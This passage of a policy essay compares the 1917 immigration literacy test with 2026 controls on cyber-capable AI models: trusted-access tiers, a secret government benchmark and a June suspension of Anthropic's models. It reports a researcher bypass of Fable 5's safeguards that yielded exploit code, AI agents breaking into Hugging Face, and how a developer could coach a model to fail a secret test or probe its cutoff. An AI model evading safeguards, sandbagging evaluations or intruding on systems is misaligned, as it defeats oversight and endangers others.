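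A third delay came even earlier, before pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model from November to January. The model did not yet exist, so it had no test scores and will not appear on any list of models that failed. Johnson's article nevertheless describes the six weeks as a delay to the release of a finished model.

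The thresholds do not explain every model that stays inside a company. A developer may keep a model back because it is unfinished, too expensive to run or more useful for research. Immigration from Italy fell in 1917 for reasons other than the literacy test, and outsiders cannot separate the causes of developers' decisions either. Anthropic's pause in general release is the clearest case, because the company named the safeguard that fell short.

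The incentives also differed. A steamship company avoided fines by screening carefully, whereas an AI company that holds back a model loses sales. Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei's partial answer, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is that companies gain from being seen to act responsibly. Amodei says that many of the thousands of recruits who have joined Anthropic did so because of some responsible practice, and that rivals became interested in copying a practice after a few recruits gave it as their reason for turning them down. Reputation may well be enough to encourage practices that cost little, but Amodei also wants legislation to govern the pace of development, which suggests that reputation alone is not enough for the expensive ones.

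Withholding a model from release also protects the public less than turning away a passenger protected the country from whatever lawmakers feared. An unreleased model still runs on computers inside the company, often with tools and sometimes with an internet connection, whereas someone who stayed in Naples could do nothing in New York. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and Mills reports that the models behind the Hugging Face break-in had not been released.

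## Choosing which users get a restricted model

A developer can also offer a model to some customers and refuse it to others, which is called trusted access. This is the AI restriction most like immigration control, because the developer has to judge people.

The best-known programmes are for computer security. Finding a flaw in a program can help a defender repair it or an attacker break in. Anthropic's ordinary models therefore block most security work, according to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), while vetted users get models with fewer blocks.

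### From chosen partners to applicants

Anthropic at first chose the users itself. In April 2026 it shared its Claude Mythos Preview model with selected defenders, under the name Project Glasswing, instead of releasing it to the public. *Introducing Project Glasswing* (Zemlin, 2026) lists eleven outside partners. Ten were large companies, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. The other was the Linux Foundation, which Zemlin runs and which supports open-source software (programs whose code anyone may read and reuse). Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in free use of the model.

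In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic chose them because an attack on their code could be catastrophic, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). For most, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had also received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

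In the same announcement, Anthropic said it expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need tools like these. Glasswing then had about 200 members, or at most about one in a thousand of the expected users, taking "hundreds of thousands" to mean at least 200,000.

Defenders have been able to apply for access since October. Anthropic now has three tiers, set out in its *Cyber Verification Program*, and OpenAI has two in its own programme, Daybreak.

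| Tier | Who can apply | What members get | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Mythos and other models, for work such as analysing malicious software and checking reported flaws | Proof of identity, a description of the work, basic account security |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | The same models, for authorised practice attacks and for writing working exploits | Certificates, accreditation or past work; background checks on staff |
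| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | The same models, for practice attacks on systems such as power grids | Authority to test such systems; a review carried out with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals from several models, but not from Astra | Proof of identity and intended use; for individuals, a physical security key |
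| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Specialised hacking models, and fewer refusals from Astra | Separate approval and stronger checks |

Anthropic aims to decide on applications for the lowest tier within two days and for Red Team Access within two weeks. Members must normally let the company keep records of their use, and its staff review any use that automatic checks flag as suspicious. Organisations already exempt from record-keeping can remain exempt. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw anyone's access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

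A refused applicant can try again after seven days, preferably with better evidence. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a form for appealing an account ban, but neither company's published rules provide an appeal against a refusal. Girolama De Marco, the widow whom officials ordered deported in 1917, was able to appeal, and she won because relatives could testify for her.

### What the evidence shows about an applicant

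Woodrow Wilson separated tests of an immigrant's quality and purpose from tests of opportunity. The developers use all of these, but rewarding quality is awkward here because a highly skilled security researcher is more useful as a defender and would also be more dangerous as an attacker.

Professional credentials are good evidence of skill but weak evidence of intentions. They also partly reflect opportunity, since courses and exams cost money and many hackers are self-taught. Public credit for discovering a flaw is fairer, because anyone with a computer and enough patience can earn it. Anthropic accepts one recent credit as sufficient professional evidence when a testing firm applies for Red Team Access, but individuals cannot apply for that tier, however many credits they have.

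An applicant's purpose matters most to whoever decides on access, but it is also the easiest thing to lie about. Both companies ask what the applicant plans to do. Anthropic also asks in-house red teams, the employees who attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses, to confirm that someone with authority over a system approves each test beforehand. This is sensible, since the owner's permission distinguishes a security test from a break-in. But Anthropic relies on the applicant's word for it, as it does for many of the security controls it requires. A client reference or a report of earlier work is harder to fake than the applicant's own assurance.

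Checking a user's passport is useful even though a passport proves neither skill nor good intentions. People may behave better if somebody can trace them, and a banned user cannot easily return under another name. Wilson's categories do not cover this benefit. The check also excludes relatively few people, since Anthropic accepts government photo identification from most countries. However, researchers who work under a pseudonym may be unwilling to provide it.

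A company's size and sector are mainly evidence of how much good giving it access would do. If its software runs hospitals, repairing that software protects many people, whether or not its staff are especially trustworthy. But judging by the number of people at risk need not favour large employers. The data-transfer program curl has more than twenty billion installations, according to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026). Stenberg, curl's lead developer, worked on it as a hobby for 23 years before it became his full-time job.

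An employer can check its staff's backgrounds, secure their computers and dismiss them. But it also brings more people. Suppose that each user has a one in 1,000 chance of misusing or leaking the model in a year, independently of the others. For a team of 75, the limit for Red Team Access, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.999^75 ≈ 7%

The risk is 0.1 per cent for a researcher working alone. The employer's precautions would have to make each team member about 75 times safer than the lone researcher for the two applications to carry equal risk. The team would presumably do more useful work, so admitting it may still be the better choice. But an organisation is not necessarily a safer applicant than an individual.

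Reviewing a record of use is the closest a developer can come to judging conduct directly. An inspector at Ellis Island saw an immigrant for a few minutes, whereas a developer can watch what a user does with the model for months and then stop serving them. A developer could therefore admit people on little evidence and move those who behave well to a higher tier. Anthropic does not list good conduct in a lower tier among its evidence for a higher one. However, according to an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, it moved existing Glasswing members to the highest tier without requiring new approval for current models. Those members had a record of use only because Anthropic had chosen them earlier.

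### A head start for defenders

The case for these programmes depends on timing. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that these companies might release them without safeguards. OpenAI similarly wants to equip trusted defenders before attackers use such tools at scale (*Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*).

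If a developer released the model to everyone at once, attackers and defenders would start looking for flaws on the same day. Attackers would have the easier job because they need only one usable flaw, while defenders have to fix every flaw and get people to install the fixes. If the developer kept the model from everyone, defenders would be no better prepared when a rival released something similar. Giving it to defenders first is better than both options, as long as they use the extra time to fix flaws.

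The first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks, and The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 by October.

Software maintainers have repaired few of the flaws in Anthropic's public register. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, went through the register in November and counted 5,276 real flaws after removing duplicates and withdrawn reports. Maintainers had repaired 217 of them, or about 4 per cent. Another 4,866 were with maintainers and awaiting repair, and Anthropic had not yet reported the remaining 193.

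This figure probably understates the repairs. The register lists only about a fifth of the roughly 38,000 findings on Anthropic's disclosure dashboard, and partners may have made repairs to their own products that it doesn't include. Garrity also found that many entries were new, with 4,613 of the 7,349 added by Anthropic since September. But even if all 217 repairs were for the 2,736 older entries, some of which were duplicates, only 8 per cent of those entries would have been repaired.

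Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk enough. By then it had manually reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. People who can check and repair flaws seem to be scarcer than models that can find them. A head start is worth much less if most of the flaws are still unrepaired when it ends.

### The dispute over who is left out

Selective access also gives the chosen companies a commercial advantage. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes AI companies as a new centre of power that helps decide which defenders get the best tools. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell protection to other businesses, so early access to Mythos could help them win customers from competitors that Anthropic did not choose.

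A small testing firm can apply for Red Team Access without an accreditation or a credited discovery, but it must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services and employ at least two certified testers. It also needs a recent report, contract or client reference. These requirements are hardest for a new firm to meet, because it may need the model to get the clients who could vouch for it. Approval covers only work on the firm's own systems, so the firm must apply again before using the model for customers.

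The developers answer that defenders can benefit from a model without direct access to it. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes building the company's models into products that defenders already use. By August, OpenAI had arranged this with 16 major security vendors, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services*. Anthropic similarly added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, its code-scanning tool, that month, according to its announcement, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). This approach works well for a hospital that needs protection, but it makes matters worse for a small security firm, because the firm's customers can now get the restricted model from its larger competitors.

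In a blog post that CyberScoop quotes, OpenAI has also objected in principle to letting anyone "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It lists "democratizing cyber defense" first among five proposals for national cyber defence, and wants trusted defenders to get the best models quickly. But it still decides whom to trust, partly by considering an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem, which a famous company can show more easily than an unknown researcher.

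For independent researchers, the problem is often that an ordinary model refuses to help. Many defenders were meeting high refusal rates in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Vetting can fix this quickly. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon, under an older version of the programme that did not include Mythos. Individuals can now get Mythos through Anthropic's lowest tier, but OpenAI's lowest tier reduces refusals only from models weaker than Astra.

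Foreign applicants face a further difficulty because Anthropic considers the legal environment in which an organisation works, including whether somebody could divert the model's abilities or force the organisation to give them access. An honest applicant can do little about either. In Wilson's terms this is close to a test of opportunity, since it depends on where the applicant lives. But unlike illiteracy, the risk of compulsion is itself part of the danger, because a government that can force an engineer to hand over a password can misuse the model however honest the engineer is.

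Access has been uneven between countries. A summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), reports that only some vetted American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 before October. Anthropic said in June it intended to extend its geographical reach much further.

How much users lose by being left out depends on how much better the restricted model is than the tools they already have. For curl, the difference seems to be small. A Mythos scan in May reported five "confirmed" security flaws, and curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. AI tools from other companies had already led to 200 to 300 fixes over eight to ten months. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than those tools and called the excitement about it mainly marketing.

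Curl was a hard test for Mythos, because it is among the most thoroughly checked programs in the world and other tools had already found the easier bugs. A neglected program might have many more flaws, but Stenberg thinks any modern AI model would find plenty of them if nobody had scanned the program with one before. The program's maintainer would gain most from the first scan, which would not require a restricted model.

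### A volunteer with no employer

Suppose a volunteer maintains a small program that thousands of companies have built into their products. The volunteer has no employer to vouch for them and lives outside the United States.

In April 2026, maintainers' best hope of using Mythos was the Linux Foundation. Zemlin had promised them free access, arguing that the best security tools should not go only to those with "the cash and the headcount". Stenberg, a well-known maintainer who lives in Sweden, accepted the foundation's offer and signed a contract but never got access. After some weeks, someone else ran the scan and sent him the report. He was content with this because he had little time to experiment with the model anyway.

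Since October, the volunteer has been able to apply directly to Anthropic as an individual. They would need a paid subscription, a passport or similar document, a secure account and a description of their work. The lowest tier covers checking whether reported flaws are real, which is most of what a maintainer needs. Writing working attacks requires Red Team Access, which they cannot get without an organisation. They could get OpenAI's lower Daybreak tier if they bought a physical security key.

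This volunteer is no longer formally excluded, but individuals had to wait six months longer for Mythos than the first partners did. That is a large part of the benefit, because the whole benefit is a head start and Anthropic expected rival models within a year. The volunteer may still be refused, with no appeal, if they live in a country whose government might compel them to share access.

They could also use the model without applying for access. Anthropic's free OSS Scanner, launched in October, checks open-source programs and sends the results to their maintainers. curl joined and received 45 reports of security flaws in one email. In the final count in Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, five were real security flaws, all of low severity, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. Acting on the last report would have introduced the flaw it warned about. The curl team worked hard for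 days to sort through the reports, and a volunteer with one evening a week might need months.

Nick Wellnhofer, who maintained the widely used program libxml2 alone and unpaid, had already had enough of such work in 2025. He announced that he would treat security flaws like any other bug, making them public when somebody reported them and fixing them when he had time, according to LWN. For a maintainer like him, access to a better flaw-finding model could simply mean more unpaid work. Money would be more useful than usage credits, because even if a maintainer uses credits to have a model draft repairs, somebody still has to check them. At Glasswing's launch, Anthropic gave open-source organisations $4 million in donations, compared with up to $100 million in usage credits for the project as a whole. Its later $35 million fund for open-source security also consists of credits, according to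 ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

The 1917 law exempted some people from the reading test because of their family ties, and officials waived it for Mexican farm workers because employers wanted their labour. Access to AI models has similar exceptions. In *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders*, Anthropic offered open-source maintainers free and faster access to an earlier security tool because so many people depend on their work. Once Anthropic approves a company, an administrator can add staff without separate applications, much as a literate man could bring in his illiterate wife.

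The volunteer is more like the blacksmith whom officials sent back from Ellis Island because the law did not let his wife, who could read, vouch for him. Developers could let trusted open-source foundations vouch for individual maintainers, including for the higher tiers. The foundations would need to do this for free, since, according to OSNews, Wellnhofer had already complained that the cost of joining them kept one-person projects from getting help.

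## The US government's access rules of 2026

Until June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves who could use their most capable models. On 2 June President Trump signed an order under which government officials would test such models before release and help choose their first users. Officials had until August to build the test, but they began restricting models in June without it.

### What the order provides

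Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), fills less than three pages of the Federal Register. In section 3, Trump gave several agencies 60 days to complete two tasks.

The order first calls for a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities", a secret set of tests of a model's computer security skills. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, sets the cutoff after consulting other officials. A model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not give a score or describe the level, so nobody could tell from reading it which existing models would qualify. The benchmark covers only computer security, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall below the cutoff.

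The agencies' second task was to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could ask whether a model it was working on counted as covered. If it did, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. Trump set no limit on how long the public might have to wait after the partners got the model.

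A model that reaches the cutoff is also treated as useful for defence. In section 2, Trump told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Anthropic and OpenAI also argue for giving defenders a head start through their own programmes.

Section 3 ends with a denial. Nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models.

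The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that major developers might decline to take part in the voluntary review, that the government might define covered models too narrowly, or that the review might be too short to find the risks. Screening tests are not usually optional. An immigrant who refused to read the slip in 1917 could not land legally, but a careless developer can skip the review by not asking whether its model is covered.

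The law firm Mintz (2026) notes that California, New York and Illinois define the models their laws cover by computing power. A developer can calculate that itself, but it has to ask the government whether the federal order covers its model. The federal approach should be better at catching an efficient model like DeepSeek-V3, but only if the developer submits it.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small number of Glasswing partners.

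At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) adds that the directive covered the company's foreign employees. Under export law, letting a foreigner in California use a controlled technology can count as exporting it. The Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the non-profit Protect Democracy filed in a later lawsuit over the government's AI rules. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

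Officials had never used this export power to control access to an AI model. Even the 2025 export rule would have left foreigners free to use American models over the internet.

The government's letter did not explain the danger. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

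When Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit code, even its own older Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the report showed that Fable 5's safeguards had a gap but not that the gap gave attackers anything new. Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government may have had evidence that it did not share. But the comparison is the right one, because a bypass matters only if it gives people something they cannot easily get elsewhere.

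Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's letter relied on Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, and to work with the government on how it released current and future models. The department kept the right to require licences again if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

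### GPT-5.6 and the partner lists

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June. Instead, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a limited preview for a small group of partners, at the government's request. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that there were about 20 partners and that the government had approved them. OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" their participation with the government.

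GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, was better in OpenAI's own tests at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out complete attacks. It found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not assemble a full working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore rated it below its Critical level for cyberattack. OpenAI had been previewing the model with officials for about a month, but they had no finished benchmark to confirm or dispute that rating.

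OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", but accepted it as the quickest route to a wider release. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad launch. By then, GPT-5.6 had spent about a month in preview with the government and 12 days with selected customers. Officials followed this sequence, which Trump's order describes, before the framework was finished.

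On 17 July, CNBC reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the administration was now deciding which organisations got new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, takes the report to mean that the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak needed government approval. The White House replied that participation was voluntary.

Some evidence on this dispute emerged in October, when the government had to list the records it was withholding from Protect Democracy. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), 28 of the listed records, nearly all emails to AI companies, identify trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. The government said it withheld these 28 because the names came from confidential customer lists submitted to the White House's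 cyber office.

It seems that the companies proposed customers and officials cleared them, which is closer to Axios' "approved" than to OpenAI's "shared". The emails run from 25 June to 17 September, so the arrangement was more than a summer stopgap. The earliest was sent five weeks before the deadline for defining a covered model, so officials either already had a provisional cutoff or were treating models as covered without one.

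### Voluntary review or licensing?

The administration's supporters can point to the text of Trump's order, which does not require any developer to submit a model and sets no penalty for refusing. The Congressional Research Service describes the arrangement as stopping short of formal licensing. In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment with the White House on independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, takes this as a sign that the country will stay with self-regulation. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), Senator Warner has proposed a bill to replace the voluntary system with a mandatory NSA review backed by penalties. Such a bill would be less necessary if the review were already compulsory.

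The government also faced a real danger, since models that can find and exploit software flaws could do great damage. A month after the directive, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic itself wrote in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

Critics answer that a company cannot freely refuse a request from officials who have just shut down its rival's best product. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no single step created a licensing regime but that the steps together amount to one. Some on the right agree with the left-leaning Center. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, calls the order a de facto licensing regime,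 an argument its author had already made when Trump signed the order.

Strictly, the June directive did not contradict the order's promise not to license models, though the Center considers it a stark contradiction. Trump promised only that nothing in section 3 would authorise licensing, and in section 5 he left the agencies' other legal powers unchanged. The Commerce Department used one of those powers. The promise therefore protected developers much less than a quick reading would suggest.

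Just Security, a law and policy website, argues that Trump could not lawfully have made licensing mandatory without a statute authorizing it, and that courts would soon have blocked an attempt. Export law gives the government statutory authority over what may go to foreigners, but not over what a company may sell to Americans. In June this distinction made no practical difference, because Anthropic could not separate its foreign users from its American ones.

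Whether a review is voluntary depends partly on what would happen to a developer that refused it. The order alone imposes no consequences for refusing. But the Commerce Department lifted its controls on the basis of Anthropic's promises to cooperate, and it can restore them if the company breaks those promises. OpenAI's case is less clear. No public record shows that officials threatened the company, and it may have agreed partly because it wanted a good relationship with the government. But it had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, and it accepted a restriction that it openly disliked.

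Licensing is the better description of what happened to these two companies in June and July, but it may not describe every developer's position. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the framework as covering models whose developers do not release their code. If that is accurate, a company that publishes an equally capable open-weight model may avoid the review. The 2025 export rule also did not cover open-weight models.

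The companies had most of the burdens of licensing without the protections of an ordinary licensing law, which would normally state what an applicant has to show, how long officials have to decide and how to challenge a refusal. Trump's order rules out legal claims based on the order itself, and the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic did not specify the problem.

Secrecy makes it harder to rule out favouritism. The Center for American Progress points out that the administration had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and argues that a president could use a hidden process to punish some companies and reward others. Officials also restricted GPT-5.6, although OpenAI was not in that fight, which is some evidence that favouritism does not explain what happened in June. But OpenAI could still serve about 20 customers, while Anthropic had to withdraw a model already on sale.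 Outsiders cannot tell whether the difference was justified without knowing how officials assessed the two models.

### The framework that nobody may read

An unnamed White House official told reporters on 3 August that the framework was complete but would not describe its contents. The official acknowledged that it was not classified, but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." The White House planned to discuss it with industry partners the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that officials also withheld the testing metrics and the date companies would start using them.

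Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. In mid-September the government handed over 132 pages of records, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 most important records, including a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it refused despite a September agreement between the two sides.

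Among other grounds, the government relied on an exemption for properly classified information. This is hard to reconcile with the official's August statement, unless someone classified the document later or the official was mistaken. As far as the public record shows, the government had not published the framework by early December.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) calls for the White House to publish its AI framework. The signatories include groups that agree on little else, such as the Center for American Progress and Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that usually campaigns against regulation.

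### A printed test and a secret one

Congress published the reading test's rules, exemptions and fines in the Immigration Act of 1917, but almost none of the equivalent information about the 2026 benchmark is public.

| | Reading test, 1917 | Cyber benchmark, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 30 to 40 ordinary words in a language the immigrant chose | Classified tests of cyber ability |
| Cutoff | Being able to read the words | Not public |
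| Exact questions | On slips that inspectors handed out | Not public |
| Who gets special treatment | Exempt groups listed in the Act | Names of trusted partners and reasons for choosing them withheld |
| Results | Officials published the number of people they rejected | Not public |

There is a good argument for hiding the benchmark's questions. A developer that wanted to avoid review could train its model to fail those particular hacking tasks while leaving most of its hacking ability intact. An immigrant coached for the reading test, by contrast, was trying to pass and would have learned at least a little reading in the process.

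Published questions can also spoil a test by accident. OpenAI feared this had happened when Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench. A realistic hacking test may include unpatched flaws, which officials could not publish without helping attackers.

This protection is weaker than it looks, because the order allows officials to share their assessments with developers, the people with the strongest reason to coach a model. Even a plain yes or no gives something away. Suppose that the cutoff could lie anywhere on a 100-point scale, and that a developer's own tests predict the secret score accurately. If it submitted a version from the middle of the remaining range each time, every answer would halve its uncertainty. After five answers it would know the cutoff to within

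100 / 2^5 ≈ 3 points

Officials could prevent this by limiting how often a developer may ask or by changing the tests. But large developers are likely to learn more about a secret cutoff over time, while the public learns nothing about it.

The danger of coaching does not justify hiding everything else about the rules. Disclosing how officials choose trusted partners, setting a deadline for decisions or granting a right of appeal would not help anyone coach a model. Protect Democracy accepts that the benchmark and the cutoff are classified and has not asked for them. It wants the text of the framework, the terms for taking part and the names of those involved. Lodge's 1896 bill likewise made the rules of the literacy test public but had each immigrant draw a test slip without seeing it first.

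Secrecy prevents outsiders from finding the test's mistakes. Critics of the reading test could check it against literacy figures for immigrants and for foreign-born criminals. To judge the NSA's cutoff in the same way, a researcher would need to know which models it covered, which it missed and what those models could actually do. Protect Democracy argues that secret rules also prevent Congress from overseeing the programme, courts from reviewing it and companies from learning why officials excluded them.

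The Fable 5 case suggests that this scrutiny can matter, because Anthropic could challenge the government's evidence only after it obtained the Amazon report and ran the same requests on other models. If officials had relied on a classified score instead, Anthropic would have had much less to check, and no one else could have checked the evidence at all.

The secrecy of the rules also puts small companies at a disadvantage. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that only the big companies have read the rules, and that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A small company working on its first powerful model may not know what officials will expect until it asks, and by then a larger rival may have spent months preparing.

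### A bar on foreigners before there was a test

The Commerce Department issued its directive banning foreign users of Fable 5 on 12 June, 50 days before the benchmark was due, so the directive cannot have replaced a test of ability that had failed. Congress, by contrast, turned to national-origin quotas in the 1920s after the reading test had disappointed its supporters.

The Asiatic Barred Zone is a somewhat closer match to the Commerce Department's ban, because neither depended on the result of a test. But Congress meant its exclusion to last, while the department dropped the ban after 18 days, once Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards and promised to cooperate.

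Trump's order does not mention nationality as a condition for using a covered model. Officials probably used nationality because they wanted to stop a model quickly and the power they had was export law, which concerns foreigners. If so, they used it more because of the law available to them than because they had judged it a good proxy for danger.

A user's nationality can be relevant. A hostile government may employ skilled hackers, and American prosecutors can reach a criminal in Chicago more easily than one in Moscow. But the danger that prompted the directive was a way of wording requests to get around Fable 5's safeguards, which would work just as well for an American.

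A ban on all foreigners is also extremely broad. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Suppose that it had 200 million users, 150 million of them foreign, and that 1,000 users would try to carry out a serious cyberattack with it, 900 of them foreign. The ban would stop 90 per cent of the attackers, which sounds impressive. But only

900 / 150,000,000 = 0.0006 per cent

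of the people it stopped would be attackers, or about one in 167,000. An attacker could also get back in with a stolen American account, which an honest student in Nairobi would presumably not use. Once Anthropic had to disable the model for everyone, the ban stopped all 1,000 attackers but also the other 199,999,000 users.

With more time, a company could check passports, as Anthropic does for some of its security customers. This would be a large change for a product that most people use without proving who they are. It would also be difficult for businesses. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, warns that companies might have to control use by foreign employees and contractors, as well as internal tools that automatically pass requests to a restricted model. For example, an American bank with one Indian engineer could break the rules unintentionally.

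Nationality still mattered for a time, even for approved users. When Mythos 5 returned on 26 June, it went to American organisations, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners four days later. The Foundation for American Innovation described the first GPT-5.6 customers as American companies too. The public does not know whether the final framework treats foreigners differently. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked in October whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which only people who have read its seven pages can answer.

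## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Someone who distrusts capability-based limits on AI could use the literacy test to argue against them:

1. The literacy test judged people by a proxy.
2. The test failed.
3. Capability gates also judge by a proxy.
4. So capability gates will fail too.

The conclusion does not follow as it stands, because some restrictions based on a proxy work tolerably well. A minimum driving age uses age as a proxy for maturity, and few people would abolish it just because some fourteen-year-olds would drive carefully. A defender of the argument has to show that the literacy test failed because reading was a poor proxy, and that a capability score is a poor proxy in the same way.

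### What reading stood in for

The test did judge people by a proxy for what most of its supporters cared about, but it measured directly what some of them wanted. Lodge feared crime and racial change, and the unions feared low wages, none of which is the same as being unable to read. But some members of Congress wanted voters who could read, and the test measured exactly that. Ganguli and Withrow describe it as one of the first broad "skill-based" immigration policies in the United States, and for anyone who wants skilled immigrants, reading is one of the skills.

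### Whether the test failed

A restriction can fail by stopping the wrong people or by stopping too few. The literacy test was a poor way to select whom to stop from the beginning. Most foreign-born criminals could read, so the test would have missed them even in the 1890s, when far more immigrants would have failed it.

Whether the literacy test stopped too few people depends on the period. Ganguli and Withrow estimate a 70 per cent fall, which makes it hard to argue that the test did nothing, though their estimate covers only eight weeks of wartime. They conclude that restrictionists succeeded "at least in the short term".

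They also found that the share of immigrants who were illiterate was slightly lower among those who arrived after the Act. This figure comes from the 1920 census, which recorded whether people could read at that time, not on arrival. Immigrants who arrived before the Act had had longer to learn, so the real fall may have been larger.

By 1921 the test was keeping out too few people to satisfy Congress. But Goldin argues that the end of open immigration dates from 1917, because "it was a simple step to move from the test to a quota". If Goldin is right, the restrictionists got what they wanted from the test even though few people failed it.

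Other immigration laws of the period also had effects that were hard to predict from their wording. Ganguli and Withrow cite a study by Massey, who found that the 1921 quota led to the arrival of men with more skilled occupations, although it counted people by nationality and did not mention skill. Another study, by Chen, found that the occupational standing of Chinese immigrants fell after the Chinese Exclusion Act of 1882, which barred certain occupational classes. Ganguli and Withrow call this surprising.

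The test therefore failed to select immigrants for character, but only partly failed to reduce their numbers. A critic of capability gates needs to rely on the first failure, because it came from using literacy as a poor proxy for character.

### A test that contains part of the danger

The argument is weakest in claiming that capability gates, like the reading test, judge by a proxy. The claim applies to compute cutoffs, since using a lot of computation is not harmful in itself. It also applies to trusted access, where a developer guesses at an applicant's intentions from passports and references. It applies much less to tests in which the model performs the dangerous task itself.

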